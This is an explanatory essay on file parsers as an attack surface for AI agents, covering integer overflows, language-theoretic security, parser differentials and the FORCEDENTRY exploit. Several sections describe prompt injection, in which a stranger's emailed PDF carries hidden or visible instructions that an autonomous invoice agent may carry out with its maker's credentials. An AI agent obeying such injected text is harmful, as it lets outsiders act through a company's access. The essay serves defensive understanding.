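# File format parsers as an attack surface of tool-using AI agents

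## How an AI agent opens a file, and what can go wrong

A parser is code that turns a file's bytes into the structure a program works on, such as the pages of a PDF, the cells of a spreadsheet or the pixels of a photograph. Parsers for images, audio and video are usually called decoders. Any program that opens files from strangers contains parsers, and they make up much of its attack surface, which is all the code that an outsider's input can reach. *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024), a set of lecture notes from Radboud University, attributes most software security problems to the way programs handle input.

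A tool-using AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that lets it open files, run code and call services. Such agents now open files from strangers. When an agent opens a PDF, ordinary parsing software normally extracts text, images or both, and the model reads those instead of the raw bytes. The agent is therefore exposed to every flaw in that software. A newer problem is that the model may act on whatever text the software extracts.

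### From an inbox to a tool call

Suppose a company has an agent that processes supplier invoices, and a stranger emails it a PDF. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, supports this kind of setup. Microsoft's workshop *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* covers triggers that fire when an email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox, so the trigger would fire before anyone at the company had looked at the email. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger then sends the agent a message about the event, called the payload, using the credentials of the person who built the agent.

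Software now has to identify the attachment's file type. It can use the extension in the file name, the media type assigned by the sender's mail program, or the first few bytes, which in a PDF normally spell "%PDF". The sender controls all three, and the identified type determines which parser runs. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, a PDF yields both text and page images for models that can process images, while a Word file yields only text. Spreadsheets are processed separately, with up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet parsed and a model-written summary added. The service accepts many file types, including eight extensions for Excel alone. Poll regards supporting many formats as a security decision, since each extra format can add another set of libraries to patch.

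A parser's permissions depend on where it runs. If the developer sends the file to a model provider, type detection and parsing happen on the provider's servers, under the provider's accounts. If the agent opens the file itself, say with a Python library on an employee's laptop, the parser usually runs with the rights of whoever started the agent and can read whatever that person can read.

The parser then unpacks the file. A PDF keeps most of its contents in streams of data, which are usually compressed and sometimes encrypted. *SAFE-PDF* (2018), a paper on detecting malicious scripts in PDFs, points out that a script can sit in several different places under several layers of encoding, so even a tool that only looks for scripts needs a full PDF parser. Inspecting a suspicious file therefore involves running the kind of code that the file might attack.

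The parsing library then runs, typically in the same process as the unpacking code and with the same rights. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) lists the libraries that language-model applications rely on, including pypdf, pdfminer, MuPDF, Poppler and PDFium. A PDF page stores text as drawing commands that put numbered characters at given positions, rather than as sentences. A library displays the page by drawing each character's shape from a font, and extracts the text by looking up which letter each number stands for and working out a reading order. The PDF standard does not require the displayed text and the extracted text to agree.

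Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a service that turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. The text reaches the model as tokens, the short chunks that a language model takes as input. Each page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, and the image uses additional tokens. Through one interface of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, the model gets only the extracted text unless the developer has switched on citations, a feature with no obvious connection to whether the model can see a chart.

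The model itself has no file permissions or network connection; it only takes in and outputs tokens. But the stranger's document is now in the same input as the instructions of the person or company the agent works for. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) makes this observation about uploaded files in general. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to add a row to the payments table, the agent's software carries it out. In a Copilot Studio agent with event triggers, that step also uses the maker's credentials. Microsoft's *Mission 10*, a training page for makers, says the agent acts "as you".

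### Why parsers fail

Poll traces insecure input handling to a few causes. Applications accept many formats, the formats are complicated, they offer more features than is safe, their definitions are sloppy, and programmers write the parsers by hand.

PDF is a good example. The current edition of its standard, PDF 2.0, is 986 pages long (ISO, 2020), and ISO confirmed it as current in 2026. Adobe first published the format in 1993, according to *ISO 32000-2:2020 is now available* by the PDF Association, an industry body. A parser that opens old files has to keep supporting old features, including ones that hardly anybody uses or tests. The standard also relies on other standards. The PDF Association lists among them the specifications for JPEG 2000 images and ICC colour profiles, so a complete PDF parser contains an image decoder and a colour-profile parser, each with its own long specification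 and its own bugs.

The rules also don't always settle what a file means. The PDF Association keeps a public list of corrections to the PDF standard, some of which concern ambiguous or apparently contradictory statements. Where the standard is unclear, two programmers can reasonably interpret it differently. Many files also break the rules, and users blame the viewer when a document won't open, so developers make their viewers tolerate errors. A file that opens without trouble may therefore still break the rules. Robinson (2020) argues in *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* that acceptance by a single parser is not a reliable sign that a file follows its format, since both parsers and specifications have bugs.

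Parsers can produce poor results even without an attacker. *AdaParse* (2025), a study of large-scale text extraction from PDFs, found that parsers substituted words, scrambled characters and dropped entire pages. The parser that dropped pages was otherwise the most accurate.

Whether such a bug is a nuisance or lets an attacker break in depends largely on the programming language. C and C++ are fast, and they let a program write to a memory address without checking that it lies within the space set aside for the data. Languages such as Python, Java and Rust normally check. Of the libraries named above, pypdf and pdfminer are written in Python, while MuPDF, Poppler and PDFium are written in C or C++. Poll cites Microsoft figures showing that roughly 70% of the security flaws the company fixed in 2019 were still memory-handling errors. He also notes that in one week in October 2018, Foxit patched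 124 security flaws in its PDF viewers and Adobe patched 47 in its own. Flaws like these helped motivate language-theoretic security, a research programme that aims to give every format a formal grammar.

### A worked example of memory corruption

Memory corruption is an error that lets input write or read outside the memory set aside for it. The arithmetic behind a common form of it fits on one line. Suppose the header of an image file declares a picture 32,768 pixels wide and 32,768 pixels high, with 4 bytes for each pixel. The decoder needs

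32,768 × 32,768 × 4 = 2^15 × 2^15 × 2^2 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 bytes.

Suppose the programmer keeps that number in a 32-bit counter, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1). The number is too large by one, so the counter rolls over to 0, like a car's odometer.

The decoder requests 0 bytes of memory. MITRE's *CWE-190*, the entry for this error in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that most memory allocators will grant such a request. The decoder then uses the declared width and height to start writing pixels, although no space has been set aside for them. The first row alone takes 131,072 bytes.

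The effect depends on what was next to the buffer. Often the program just crashes. But if the pixels overwrite data that the program relies on, such as the address of the code it will run next, whoever chose the pixels may be able to control what the program does. In the most elaborate attacks, the crafted file drives what researchers call a weird machine, an unintended computer inside the program.

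The declared size is legal. The *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2*, for instance, allows up to 2^31 − 1 pixels on each side, so a check that the header follows the format's rules would let this image through. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and puts such cases in a separate class, where the specification allows more input than the program can safely handle. One of its examples is a 16-bit length counter in Windows' domain-name server, which overflowed on valid records and let remote attackers run code.

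Programmers can fix this with a short check that does the multiplication in a wider integer, compares the result with a limit the program can handle, and rejects the image before allocating memory if it is too large. They have known this for decades and still forget. GCVE's *Integer Overflow or Wraparound*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 4,667 vulnerabilities of this type. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a July 2026 advisory for the image editor GIMP, in which the product of two declared dimensions overflows a 32-bit integer, but the only reported effect is that the plugin aborts.

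### Three kinds of harm

A hostile file can corrupt the parser, as in the example above. The attacker then has whatever rights the parser had, on the provider's server or on the employee's laptop. The model's resistance to manipulation doesn't help, because the damage happens before the model receives any of the file's contents. Engineers limit the damage with a sandbox, which restricts the files, network connections and system functions a program can reach.

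A file can also do harm through a parser that works as its programmers intended. Document formats allow a file to refer to another file or to an internet address, and a parser may follow the reference. Pandoc's *A note on security* warns that when pandoc, a widely used document converter, reads a web page that embeds another page, it tries to fetch the embedded content from the local disk or the network. On a server, an untrusted page could therefore reveal anything the server process can read, or send requests to machines that only the server can reach. Other formats and options also risk exposing local files, and for several of these the note recommends pandoc's sandbox mode, although some output formats then lose their images. Poll distinguishes between exploiting bugs and exploiting features. These attacks exploit a feature, because the parser is meant to fetch addresses and a stranger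 can choose which address it fetches. Writing the parser in a safer programming language would not prevent them.

Finally, even if the parser is not compromised and accesses nothing it shouldn't, its output can mislead or instruct the model. Liu and Ming tested 16 sets of PDF-processing software and 7 commercial language-model services for cases in which the extracted text differs from the visible page. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of the 25 kinds of discrepancy they collected, and the worst to 21. The software that prepared the document mattered more than the model that read it. Their test documents contained false claims but no commands, so a model could summarize the extracted text faithfully and still give the user a wrong summary. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) shows that Office files have the same weakness.

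When text that a model reads contains a command, and the model follows it as if it came from its user, the attack is called a prompt injection. The command need not be hidden. A visible sentence on page 40 of a contract is enough if no person reads that page.

A defence against one of these harms may not prevent the others. Rewriting a C library in Rust removes most memory corruption, but the library can still fetch addresses given in a file. A sandbox without a network connection prevents the fetching, but misleading text in the file still reaches the agent.

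### What an agent changes

People routinely open files from strangers with many of the same libraries that agents use, so part of an agent's exposure is an old problem. The differences are when the file gets opened, who chooses the software, and what happens afterwards.

A person can choose not to open an attachment. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no action by the person attacked, because software opens the file by itself. Ali and colleagues cite a 2020 report on Apple's mail app, in which the arrival of a crafted email was enough. This was an alarming exception on a phone, but an agent with an email trigger normally handles incoming mail without anyone acting. Microsoft's triggers can also respond to a new file in OneDrive or SharePoint, and the agent's maker sets them up so that nobody has to click. A link may work in place of an attachment, since OpenAI's and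 Anthropic's services both accept a web address instead of a file.

An agent may also pick its own tools. For spreadsheet work that needs detailed analysis, OpenAI recommends giving the model a shell (a command line on a hosted machine). The model then chooses which program opens the file, and if one library fails on a strange document, it may try another. Even if a developer has carefully selected one PDF parser, the model may use others installed on the same machine. Copilot Studio agents, by contrast, can choose only among actions that the agent's author has defined, which limits the damage to what those actions permit.

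An agent may also follow instructions it finds in a file's text. A person who finds an odd instruction in an invoice will probably ignore it or ask a colleague. Microsoft's trigger payloads can hold the content of an event and the maker's directions for handling it in one message, and the agent has to tell the two apart by reading. If it mistakes content for directions, it can use its credentials to carry them out. An agent that runs without supervision needs working logins for every step that requires one, and Microsoft warns makers that people who use a published agent of this kind may be able to reach data, or prompt actions, with the maker's own access. Someone who has no account at the company may therefore be able to act through the agent's account by sending it a PDF.

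## Language-theoretic security: treating input as a formal language

Most parsers with exploitable flaws already contain many checks on their input. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is a proposal about what those checks should enforce and when they should run. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that a program's valid inputs form a formal language. The code that handles input therefore acts as a recogniser for that language, even if nobody designed it as one, and it should finish recognising the input before the program does anything else with it.

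A formal language is a set of strings. All valid PNG files make up a language, and so do all valid dates. A grammar is a finite set of rules that picks out exactly the strings in the set. A recogniser only decides whether a string belongs to the set, so a PNG recogniser doesn't draw the picture or reserve memory for it. The slogan on the LangSec website is "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) requires a parser to be sound (it accepts nothing outside the language), complete (it accepts everything in the language) and terminating (it always finishes). These requirements cover every possible input, which is unusual in engineering. Bratus, one of the founders of LangSec, told Farrow (2020), in *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, that engineers design a bridge for a certain wind speed, while a parser is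 supposed to withstand any input.

### How hard a language is to recognise

Whether anyone can write a correct recogniser depends on the language. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by their expressive power, and each rank corresponds to a machine of a certain strength. In the table, a question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. The membership question is whether a given string is in the language, and the equivalence question is whether two grammars define the same language.

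| Class of language | Machine needed | Membership decidable? | Equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine: a fixed number of states and no other memory | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | The same plus a stack, with no guessing | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | The same plus a stack, with guessing allowed | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Yes | No |
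| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine with unlimited memory | Not in general | No |

The stack lets a machine match nested brackets, since it can add a mark for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. The deterministic row is a later refinement of Chomsky's scheme. Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly equate it with the unambiguous grammars, which give each string only one structure. Palindromes of even length have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine that reads from left to right without guessing can't tell when it has reached the middle.

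LangSec's two design principles come from the last two columns.

The membership column shows why the input language should be as simple as possible. For a format in the bottom row, no recogniser can always finish and be right about every input. A programmer who writes validity checks for such a format is approximating an answer to an unsolvable problem, perhaps without knowing it, and more testing won't make the checks right for every input. Sassaman and colleagues also argue that a parser should have only the computing power it needs, just as security engineers give a program only the file permissions it needs, because crafted input may be able to use whatever power the parser has. TrueType fonts, for example, contain a complete programming language for adjusting the shapes of letters. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2011 flaw in which an attacker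 who had corrupted memory could use that language to manipulate the memory of the operating system's core.

When one program writes or checks a message and another reads it, security depends on both interpreting it the same way, so their parsers must be equivalent. As the equivalence column shows, an algorithm can in principle confirm that two parsers accept the same inputs if both follow deterministic context-free grammars. For the more complex classes, no algorithm can do this for every pair. LangSec therefore recommends keeping input languages no more complex than deterministic context-free, and generating parsers from a grammar instead of writing them by hand.

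I think it is easy to read too much into the word "undecidable" here.

It means that no single method works for all pairs of grammars, though a person may still be able to prove that two particular grammars agree. The decidable row is also less useful in practice than it looks. Momot and colleagues concede that the known procedure for comparing deterministic context-free grammars is hardly practical for software developers. The theorem is also about grammars, while most parsers in use are handwritten programs with no grammar behind them.

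### One record, read in two ways

In a very small format, a record consists of one byte that holds a number n, followed by exactly n bytes of text and nothing else. A server receives a record and sends the text back. The number 5 followed by HELLO is a valid record of 6 bytes. If a stranger sends the number 200 followed by HELLO, the message is also 6 bytes, but it is invalid because it contains only 5 of the 200 bytes of text it declares.

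A full recogniser reads the 200, calculates that a valid record would have 1 + 200 = 201 bytes, and rejects the record because only 6 bytes arrived. No other code ever handles it. When a record is valid, the recogniser passes on text whose length it has checked, so later code can rely on that length.

In a program with scattered checks, one function might read the declared length of 200 and reserve 200 bytes for the reply. Another might check that the record doesn't exceed the server's maximum message size, and the record passes. A third copies 200 bytes into the reply, starting at the beginning of the text. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but none compares the declared length with the real one. The copy runs 195 bytes past the end of the 5-byte text, and the server sends the stranger whatever was stored there.

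This is essentially what happened in Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which answered requests whose real content was shorter than their declared length. Momot and colleagues call the scattered style shotgun parsing, in which the programmer spreads checks through the code and hopes that one of them catches each bad case. Its basic weakness is that when a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of an invalid input, and its state is hard to determine.

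Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 and judged that LangSec practices would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to attempts to process invalid input. These are retrospective judgements by advocates of the method, so the total is probably generous. They attributed none of the 47 to an input language more complex than deterministic context-free, so in this sample the benefit came from finishing recognition before processing rather than from limiting grammar complexity.

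### When two parsers disagree

Suppose an untrusted sender sends a record with the number 5 followed by HELLOWORLD. One parser reads five letters and ignores the rest, while another ignores the number and reads everything to the end. Neither crashes or accesses memory it shouldn't, but they get different text from the same bytes, which is called a parser differential. If a security scanner uses one parser and an agent uses the other, the scanner approves text that differs from what the agent will read. A full recogniser would reject the record because the number doesn't match the ten letters that follow it.

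The classic case involves the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Sassaman and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman compared how different libraries read the name in a certificate. An authority could read a harmless name and sign the certificate, while a browser read the name of somebody else's site in the same bytes. Momot and colleagues count more than 20 such differentials in that study. They also cite the Android "Master Key" bugs, where the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app read the same ZIP package differently. An attacker could get one set of files verified and another installed. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps.

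Safer programming languages don't remove this problem. Bratus told Farrow that memory safety without a clear definition of valid input can even help attackers, because they no longer have to worry about crashing the program.

Two parsers that accept the same set of files can still build different structures from them. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) discusses a stronger requirement, that two grammars also produce the same parse trees. Whether they do is decidable for all context-free grammars, although whether they accept the same set of files is not. The check that matters more for security is therefore available for a wider class of grammars than LangSec recommends. However, two correct grammars written by different people may produce differently shaped trees for harmless reasons, and the check would report a difference.

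### Weird machines

An attacker can exploit a parser bug with a file that makes the program carry out the attacker's plan. Hackers had long informally described this as programming a "weird machine". In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien complained that LangSec writers used the term vaguely, and defined it.

Dullien starts with the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a set of intended states and rules for moving between them. The real program emulates that machine on a general-purpose processor. Some of the processor's states represent intended states, and others occur on the way from one intended state to another. Dullien calls any other state a weird state. A bug or a hardware fault can put the program into one.

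The program keeps running and applies steps designed for intended states to a weird state. Each further piece of input triggers another such step, so the input works like a list of instructions for a computer that nobody designed, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. In FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones, the instructions were drawing operations in a JBIG2 image.

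The definition lets Dullien prove things about exploitability. The test case is a small program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and reveals a secret only to someone who sends the matching 32-bit password. The attacker gets an unrealistic amount of help: they may pause the program at any point and flip any single bit of memory outside the processor's registers. Dullien writes the program in two ways. If it keeps the pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next, one flipped bit is enough to steal a secret. If it keeps them in a plain array, the flip is worth no more than about 10,000 extra guesses. With 2^32 possible passwords, that adds at most

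10,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1/430,000

to the attacker's chance of success. Both versions do the same job for an honest user, so the difference comes entirely from the data structure. This supports LangSec's preference for simple machinery, but it also shows a limit of recognisers. A recogniser can keep crafted input from causing a weird state, and it can do nothing about a state that a hardware fault causes.

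### Length fields do not fit the hierarchy

The record with a length byte is about as simple as a binary format gets, yet formats of this type are more complex than LangSec recommends. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledged in their technical report that a grammar is at least context-sensitive if the value of one element affects the structure of another, as in most network protocols and many file formats. Lucas and colleagues treat the mismatch between such formats and LangSec's recommendation as a shortcoming of the classic Chomsky hierarchy.

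The reason is easiest to see if the length is in decimal digits, without leading zeros, and the text is a row of a's. Then 3aaa is valid and 4aaa is not. A theorem called the pumping lemma gives a property of every context-free language: any long enough string in it contains one or two short pieces that one can repeat together, any number of times, without leaving the language. A piece that contains both digits and letters won't do here, since repeating it would put digits after letters. So suppose that each repetition adds k digits to the number and m letters to a text that began with n letters. After i repetitions, the text has

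n + i·m letters,

while the number, if k is at least 1, has grown to at least

10^(i·k).

If k is positive, the number soon exceeds the length of the text. If k is 0, the text grows and the number stays the same. In both cases the number no longer equals the text's length, so the language can't be context-free.

In principle, a finite-state machine can still handle real length fields, because their fixed size makes the language finite and a finite-state machine can recognise any finite language. But to count down the remaining bytes in a single record, which a programmer does with one integer variable, the machine needs roughly 256 states for a one-byte field and more than 4 billion for a four-byte field. Lucas and colleagues mention the alternative of a lookup table of all valid files, which would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

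Researchers have since defined classes that fit better. The calc-regular languages, introduced in 2017, extend regular expressions with a rule for length fields, and a machine can recognise them in time proportional to the input's length. But they can't handle arbitrarily deep nested brackets, which JSON needs, or jumps to an address elsewhere in the file, which PDF needs for its table of objects. Lucas and colleagues list no result on whether equivalence is decidable for calc-regular languages.

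Of the 11 formats and protocols that Lucas and colleagues classify, only JSON and web addresses are context-free. The others include PNG, ZIP, PDF and HTTP/1.1. Lucas and colleagues place ABNF, the grammar notation of internet standards, at exactly the context-free level. Its repetition rule repeats an element a number of times fixed in the grammar and can't take that number from the input, so the rule can't easily express length fields, contrary to what Momot and colleagues had suggested.

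LangSec's advice to recognize the full input before processing it still applies, because comparing 1 + n with the number of bytes received takes one line of code. Its advice to use no more computing power than necessary also still applies, provided the parser is allowed a counter. But for most formats in use, LangSec's guarantee that an algorithm can compare two parsers no longer holds.

New formats can still be designed to stay within the limit.

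CBCL, Hugo O'Connor's message language for AI agents, is in the programme of the 2026 LangSec workshop. It lets agents define new vocabulary for each other but restricts every message, including the definitions, to a deterministic context-free language.

### SafeDocs, EverParse and PickleFuzzer

The largest attempt to apply LangSec to existing files was SafeDocs, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA (2018) announced it as a way to write machine-readable descriptions of document formats and derive safer subsets of them. DARPA (2025) explained that an earlier programme on military systems had found that parsers accounted for a significant fraction of software vulnerabilities. Wyatt's *A SafeDocs update* (2020) names LangSec as the philosophy behind SafeDocs, and DOT&E's *SafeDocs* (2023), a Pentagon project page, lists Bratus as the programme's lead.

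PDF became the main test. According to DARPA, participants filed 117 corrections to ambiguous passages in the PDF 2.0 standard, and ISO fully resolved and approved 88 of them. Each ambiguity could cause parser differentials. The participants also built the Arlington PDF Model, the first vendor-neutral definition of PDF's data objects that both people and software can read. A program can compare the objects in a file with this definition instead of relying on one programmer's reading of the 986-page standard.

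These are real achievements in work on the standard, but they don't show that PDF software has fewer exploitable flaws. The model covers PDF's own objects but not the formats of the fonts and images inside a file. PDF also remains the hardest format in Lucas and colleagues' comparison. A PDF can contain JavaScript, and a parser can check that the script is grammatical. But if "valid" means that the script also runs without error, no algorithm can decide in general whether a PDF is valid.

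EverParse, a Microsoft tool described by Lucas and colleagues, relies on mathematical proofs to make parsers safe. Programmers assemble a parser from small components in F*, a programming language that supports such proofs, and in Low*, a subset of F*. They then prove that the code is memory-safe and that the parser and the matching serialiser, the code that writes the format, are inverses, so writing a message and reading it back gives the original message. From this, EverParse generates a C parser that reads the input in place, without copying it, so safety need not make parsing slower.

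This resolves much of the difficulty with undecidable equivalence, because a proof about one format doesn't require an algorithm that works for every format in its class. Someone must still define the format precisely, which took a government programme in the case of PDF.

Some formats have no specification. One is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which people often use to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file, so a malicious file can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face, a site that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, therefore runs scanners for malicious pickles. The scanners have to interpret a file exactly as Python will.

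Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, tested whether that is the case. Python has three pickle readers. Two load files, and the third, which scanners depend on, only lists a file's instructions. Without a specification to work from, Applegate and Kellas derived a grammar from the readers' source code. Their program used the grammar to generate random valid files, ran each file through all three readers, and recorded any difference in errors or stored data. It found 14 discrepancies, all in the first 10 minutes. Four were critical because the reader that scanners use failed on a file that at least one of the loading readers accepted, so a malicious model could get past the scanner. A researcher who examined the code by hand for about 60 hours also found 14 discrepancies, 10 of which were the same.

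Applegate and Kellas reported the discrepancies to Python's maintainers, who had released six fixes by publication. For some of the others, the maintainers didn't think the extra checks were worth adding. Without a specification, it was often unclear which reader was wrong.

In 2020 Bratus told Farrow that there was not yet an effective way to search for parser differentials by automated random testing. PickleFuzzer is evidence that a grammar, even one reconstructed afterwards, makes such a search easy. The grammar doesn't make pickle safe, because a valid pickle can still run hostile code. A recogniser would accept it, and all three readers could agree on every byte. LangSec's advice to limit an input format's computing power applies here more than its advice about equivalence, because a format for storing model weights doesn't need to be a programming language.

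### Files that break the rules

Real files often break the rules of their format, and users want them to open anyway. A strict recogniser would therefore reject documents that every other viewer displays, which is the obvious objection to using one. Internet software also has a tradition of tolerating malformed input. In his specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel told programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others", and the early internet arguably owed some of its success to that advice.

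Sassaman and colleagues accept that tolerating malformed input helps different systems work together, but they object that each program tolerates it in its own way, so parsers that agree on valid input can interpret broken input differently. Momot and colleagues go further and blame the habit of repairing faulty files for making PDF and Flash the top targets for attack. An attacker can use the repair step as part of the exploit, and a scanner can't distinguish a harmless defect from a hostile one.

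If a program has to support a common defect, proponents of language-theoretic security want its developers to amend the specification so that the defect becomes part of the language, with a defined meaning, and to reject whatever is still outside. SafeDocs followed the same plan. According to the paraphrase of its aims in the PDF Association's *DARPA’s SafeDocs initiative*, researchers would first record the syntax that files really use, including rule-breaking syntax that parsers deliberately accept. They would then look for a simpler subset that keeps the format's essential functions, and build verified parsers for that subset.

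This is a good answer to the claim that messy formats can't have grammars, but a weaker one to the commercial problem. A viewer that rejects files outside the amended language still loses users to one that opens them, unless most vendors switch together. Validation also slows programs down. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith said that the overhead of full validation at every function boundary deters adoption, and proposed skipping checks on values that haven't changed since the last check.

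A company that runs an agent can restrict its input more easily than the maker of a viewer can. It can decide that its invoice agent accepts only a small subset of PDF, without scripts or rare image formats, and have the agent ask the supplier for another copy when a file fails. The grammar for that subset also has to include the limits of the program behind it, because following a format's rules doesn't make a file safe, as the image of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels showed. Text is harder to restrict. Any grammar that lets an invoice contain ordinary sentences will also accept a sentence addressed to the language model, which has no input grammar of its own.

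## FORCEDENTRY: an image decoder attacked through iMessage

Phones automatically opened files from strangers long before AI agents did. A phone must decode an incoming picture or video to show a preview of it, and anyone who knows the phone's number can send one.

In July 2015 the security company Zimperium announced that its researcher Joshua Drake had found several memory-corruption flaws in Stagefright, Android's library for processing audio and video. Avraham, Drake and Bassen (2015), in *Experts Found a Unicorn in the Heart of Android*, explained that an attacker could send a crafted media file in a multimedia message, run code on the phone while its owner slept, and then delete the message. They estimated that 950 million devices contained the vulnerable code. Google added fixes to its own code within 48 hours, but most users had to wait for their phone's manufacturer to release an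 update, and phones more than 18 months old were unlikely to get one. That October, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recorded a second set of flaws that crafted MP3 and MP4 files could trigger.

Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) traces most of the Stagefright flaws to integer overflow, the same error as in the worked example of the 32,768-pixel image. The first patch for one flaw still allowed an overflow because its check mixed 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Google therefore had the compiler add overflow checks throughout the media code, so an overflow now stops the program before it can corrupt memory.

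The flaws were so serious because the parsers ran in mediaserver, the same process as the code that operated the camera, the microphone and Bluetooth. That process also had internet access, and a parser needs none of these. SecurityWeek reported that Google was patching critical mediaserver flaws almost every month after Stagefright. In Android 7 (2016), Google split up the process and moved the parsers into sandboxes with few or no permissions. An attacker who took over Stagefright could still run code, but only in a process without access to the microphone, the user's photos or the internet.

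### Apple's image library and BlastDoor

iPhones had a similar weakness. In January 2020 Groß (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described how an attacker who knew only a person's phone number or email address could take over their iPhone through iMessage within minutes. Apple had fixed that flaw the previous August.

That April, Groß (2020) examined ImageIO, Apple's image library. Popular messaging apps passed received bytes to it to make a thumbnail for the notification, before the user had touched the message. ImageIO chooses a decoder based on a file's first bytes. It supported about 25 formats, including PDF, Photoshop files, graphics textures and a format that was probably for Animoji. Groß fuzzed ImageIO on one Mac Mini, feeding it large numbers of automatically altered files and watching for crashes. Starting from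 about 700 sample images, this found six bugs in a few weeks. A larger run on OpenEXR, an image library bundled into ImageIO, found eight more.

Groß recommended that messaging apps accept only a handful of formats for automatic previews. The sender's phone could convert anything else before sending it.

Later that year Apple introduced BlastDoor in iOS 14. Groß (2021) spent about a week reverse-engineering it and found that it was a separate service that did almost all the parsing of untrusted data in iMessages. Apple had written most of it in Swift, a largely memory-safe language, although some steps still relied on older C code. Its sandbox blocked outgoing network connections and nearly all access to files. According to a comment in the sandbox configuration, the aim was to make the service "as close to compute-only as possible". Apple also slowed attacks that depend on repeated crashes.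 The wait before a restart doubles after each crash, up to about 20 minutes, so an attack that used to take minutes would take hours.

BlastDoor can protect a phone only from files that the phone opens inside it.

### A PDF named as a GIF

In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found Pegasus, spyware that the company NSO Group sells to governments. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton et al., 2021) reports that a later examination of the phone's backup found 31 files with names ending in ".gif", received just before the infection. Twenty-seven were actually copies of one small Photoshop file that crashed the receiving process, and four were PDFs. Marczak and colleagues attributed the attack to NSO with high confidence, partly because the spyware had incompletely deleted its traces in a way they had seen only with Pegasus.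 They believed the attack had been in use since at least February 2021 and suspected that NSO had developed it to get around BlastDoor.

Citizen Lab shared a sample with Project Zero, where Beer and Groß worked out how the attack got in. Apple wanted GIFs in a conversation to loop forever, which meant changing the repeat count stored in the file. A process called IMTranscoderAgent, which ran outside BlastDoor, did this for every received image whose name ended in ".gif" before the message appeared. Judging by its name, the function it used was probably meant to copy the file and edit the count. Instead, the function decoded the whole image with ImageIO and saved it as a new GIF. ImageIO ignored the file name and chose a decoder based on the content.

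The sender therefore controlled both which process opened the file, through its name, and which decoder ran there, through its content. More than 20 formats could reach a process that needed only one, and Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The mismatch between name and content resembles a parser differential, except that the software checking the name never read the file's bytes.

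The attackers chose PDF. Apple's PDF parser decoded JBIG2, a compression format for scanned pages, with code from Xpdf, an open-source PDF viewer.

### How a format for scanned pages could compute

JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce, and handles only black and white pixels. A JBIG2 encoder looks for shapes that recur on a page, such as the letter e, and stores one copy of each, with a list of the places where it appears. The decoder then draws that copy in each place. A poor encoder can confuse similar characters. Beer and Groß mention scanned invoices that came out with different figures, and such errors are one reason the format fell out of favour.

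To restore the exact original, a file can also store how each letter differed from the shared copy. In a row of eight pixels, with 1 for black and 0 for white, this could look as follows:

| Row | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Shared copy | 00111100 |
| Stored difference | 00000100 |
| Result | 00111000 |

The decoder combines the first two rows with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. JBIG2 allows a series of such corrections, each using XOR, AND, OR or XNOR. A correction can also use pixels that earlier commands drew.

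These operations are the logic gates from which engineers build processors. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. XOR with a constant 1 flips a bit. Together they make a NAND gate:

| a | b | a AND b | (a AND b) XOR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. Addition, for instance, starts with two binary digits, whose sum has the last digit a XOR b and the carry a AND b. For 1 + 1 this gives 0 and carry 1, or binary 10, which is 2. A chain of such steps, with each carry passed along, adds numbers of any fixed length. A circuit can also make choices. The expression

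(c AND x) OR ((NOT c) AND y)

equals x if c is 1 and y if c is 0, which does the work of an "if" statement. So pixels can serve as memory and drawing commands as arithmetic, although nobody gave JBIG2 a scripting language.

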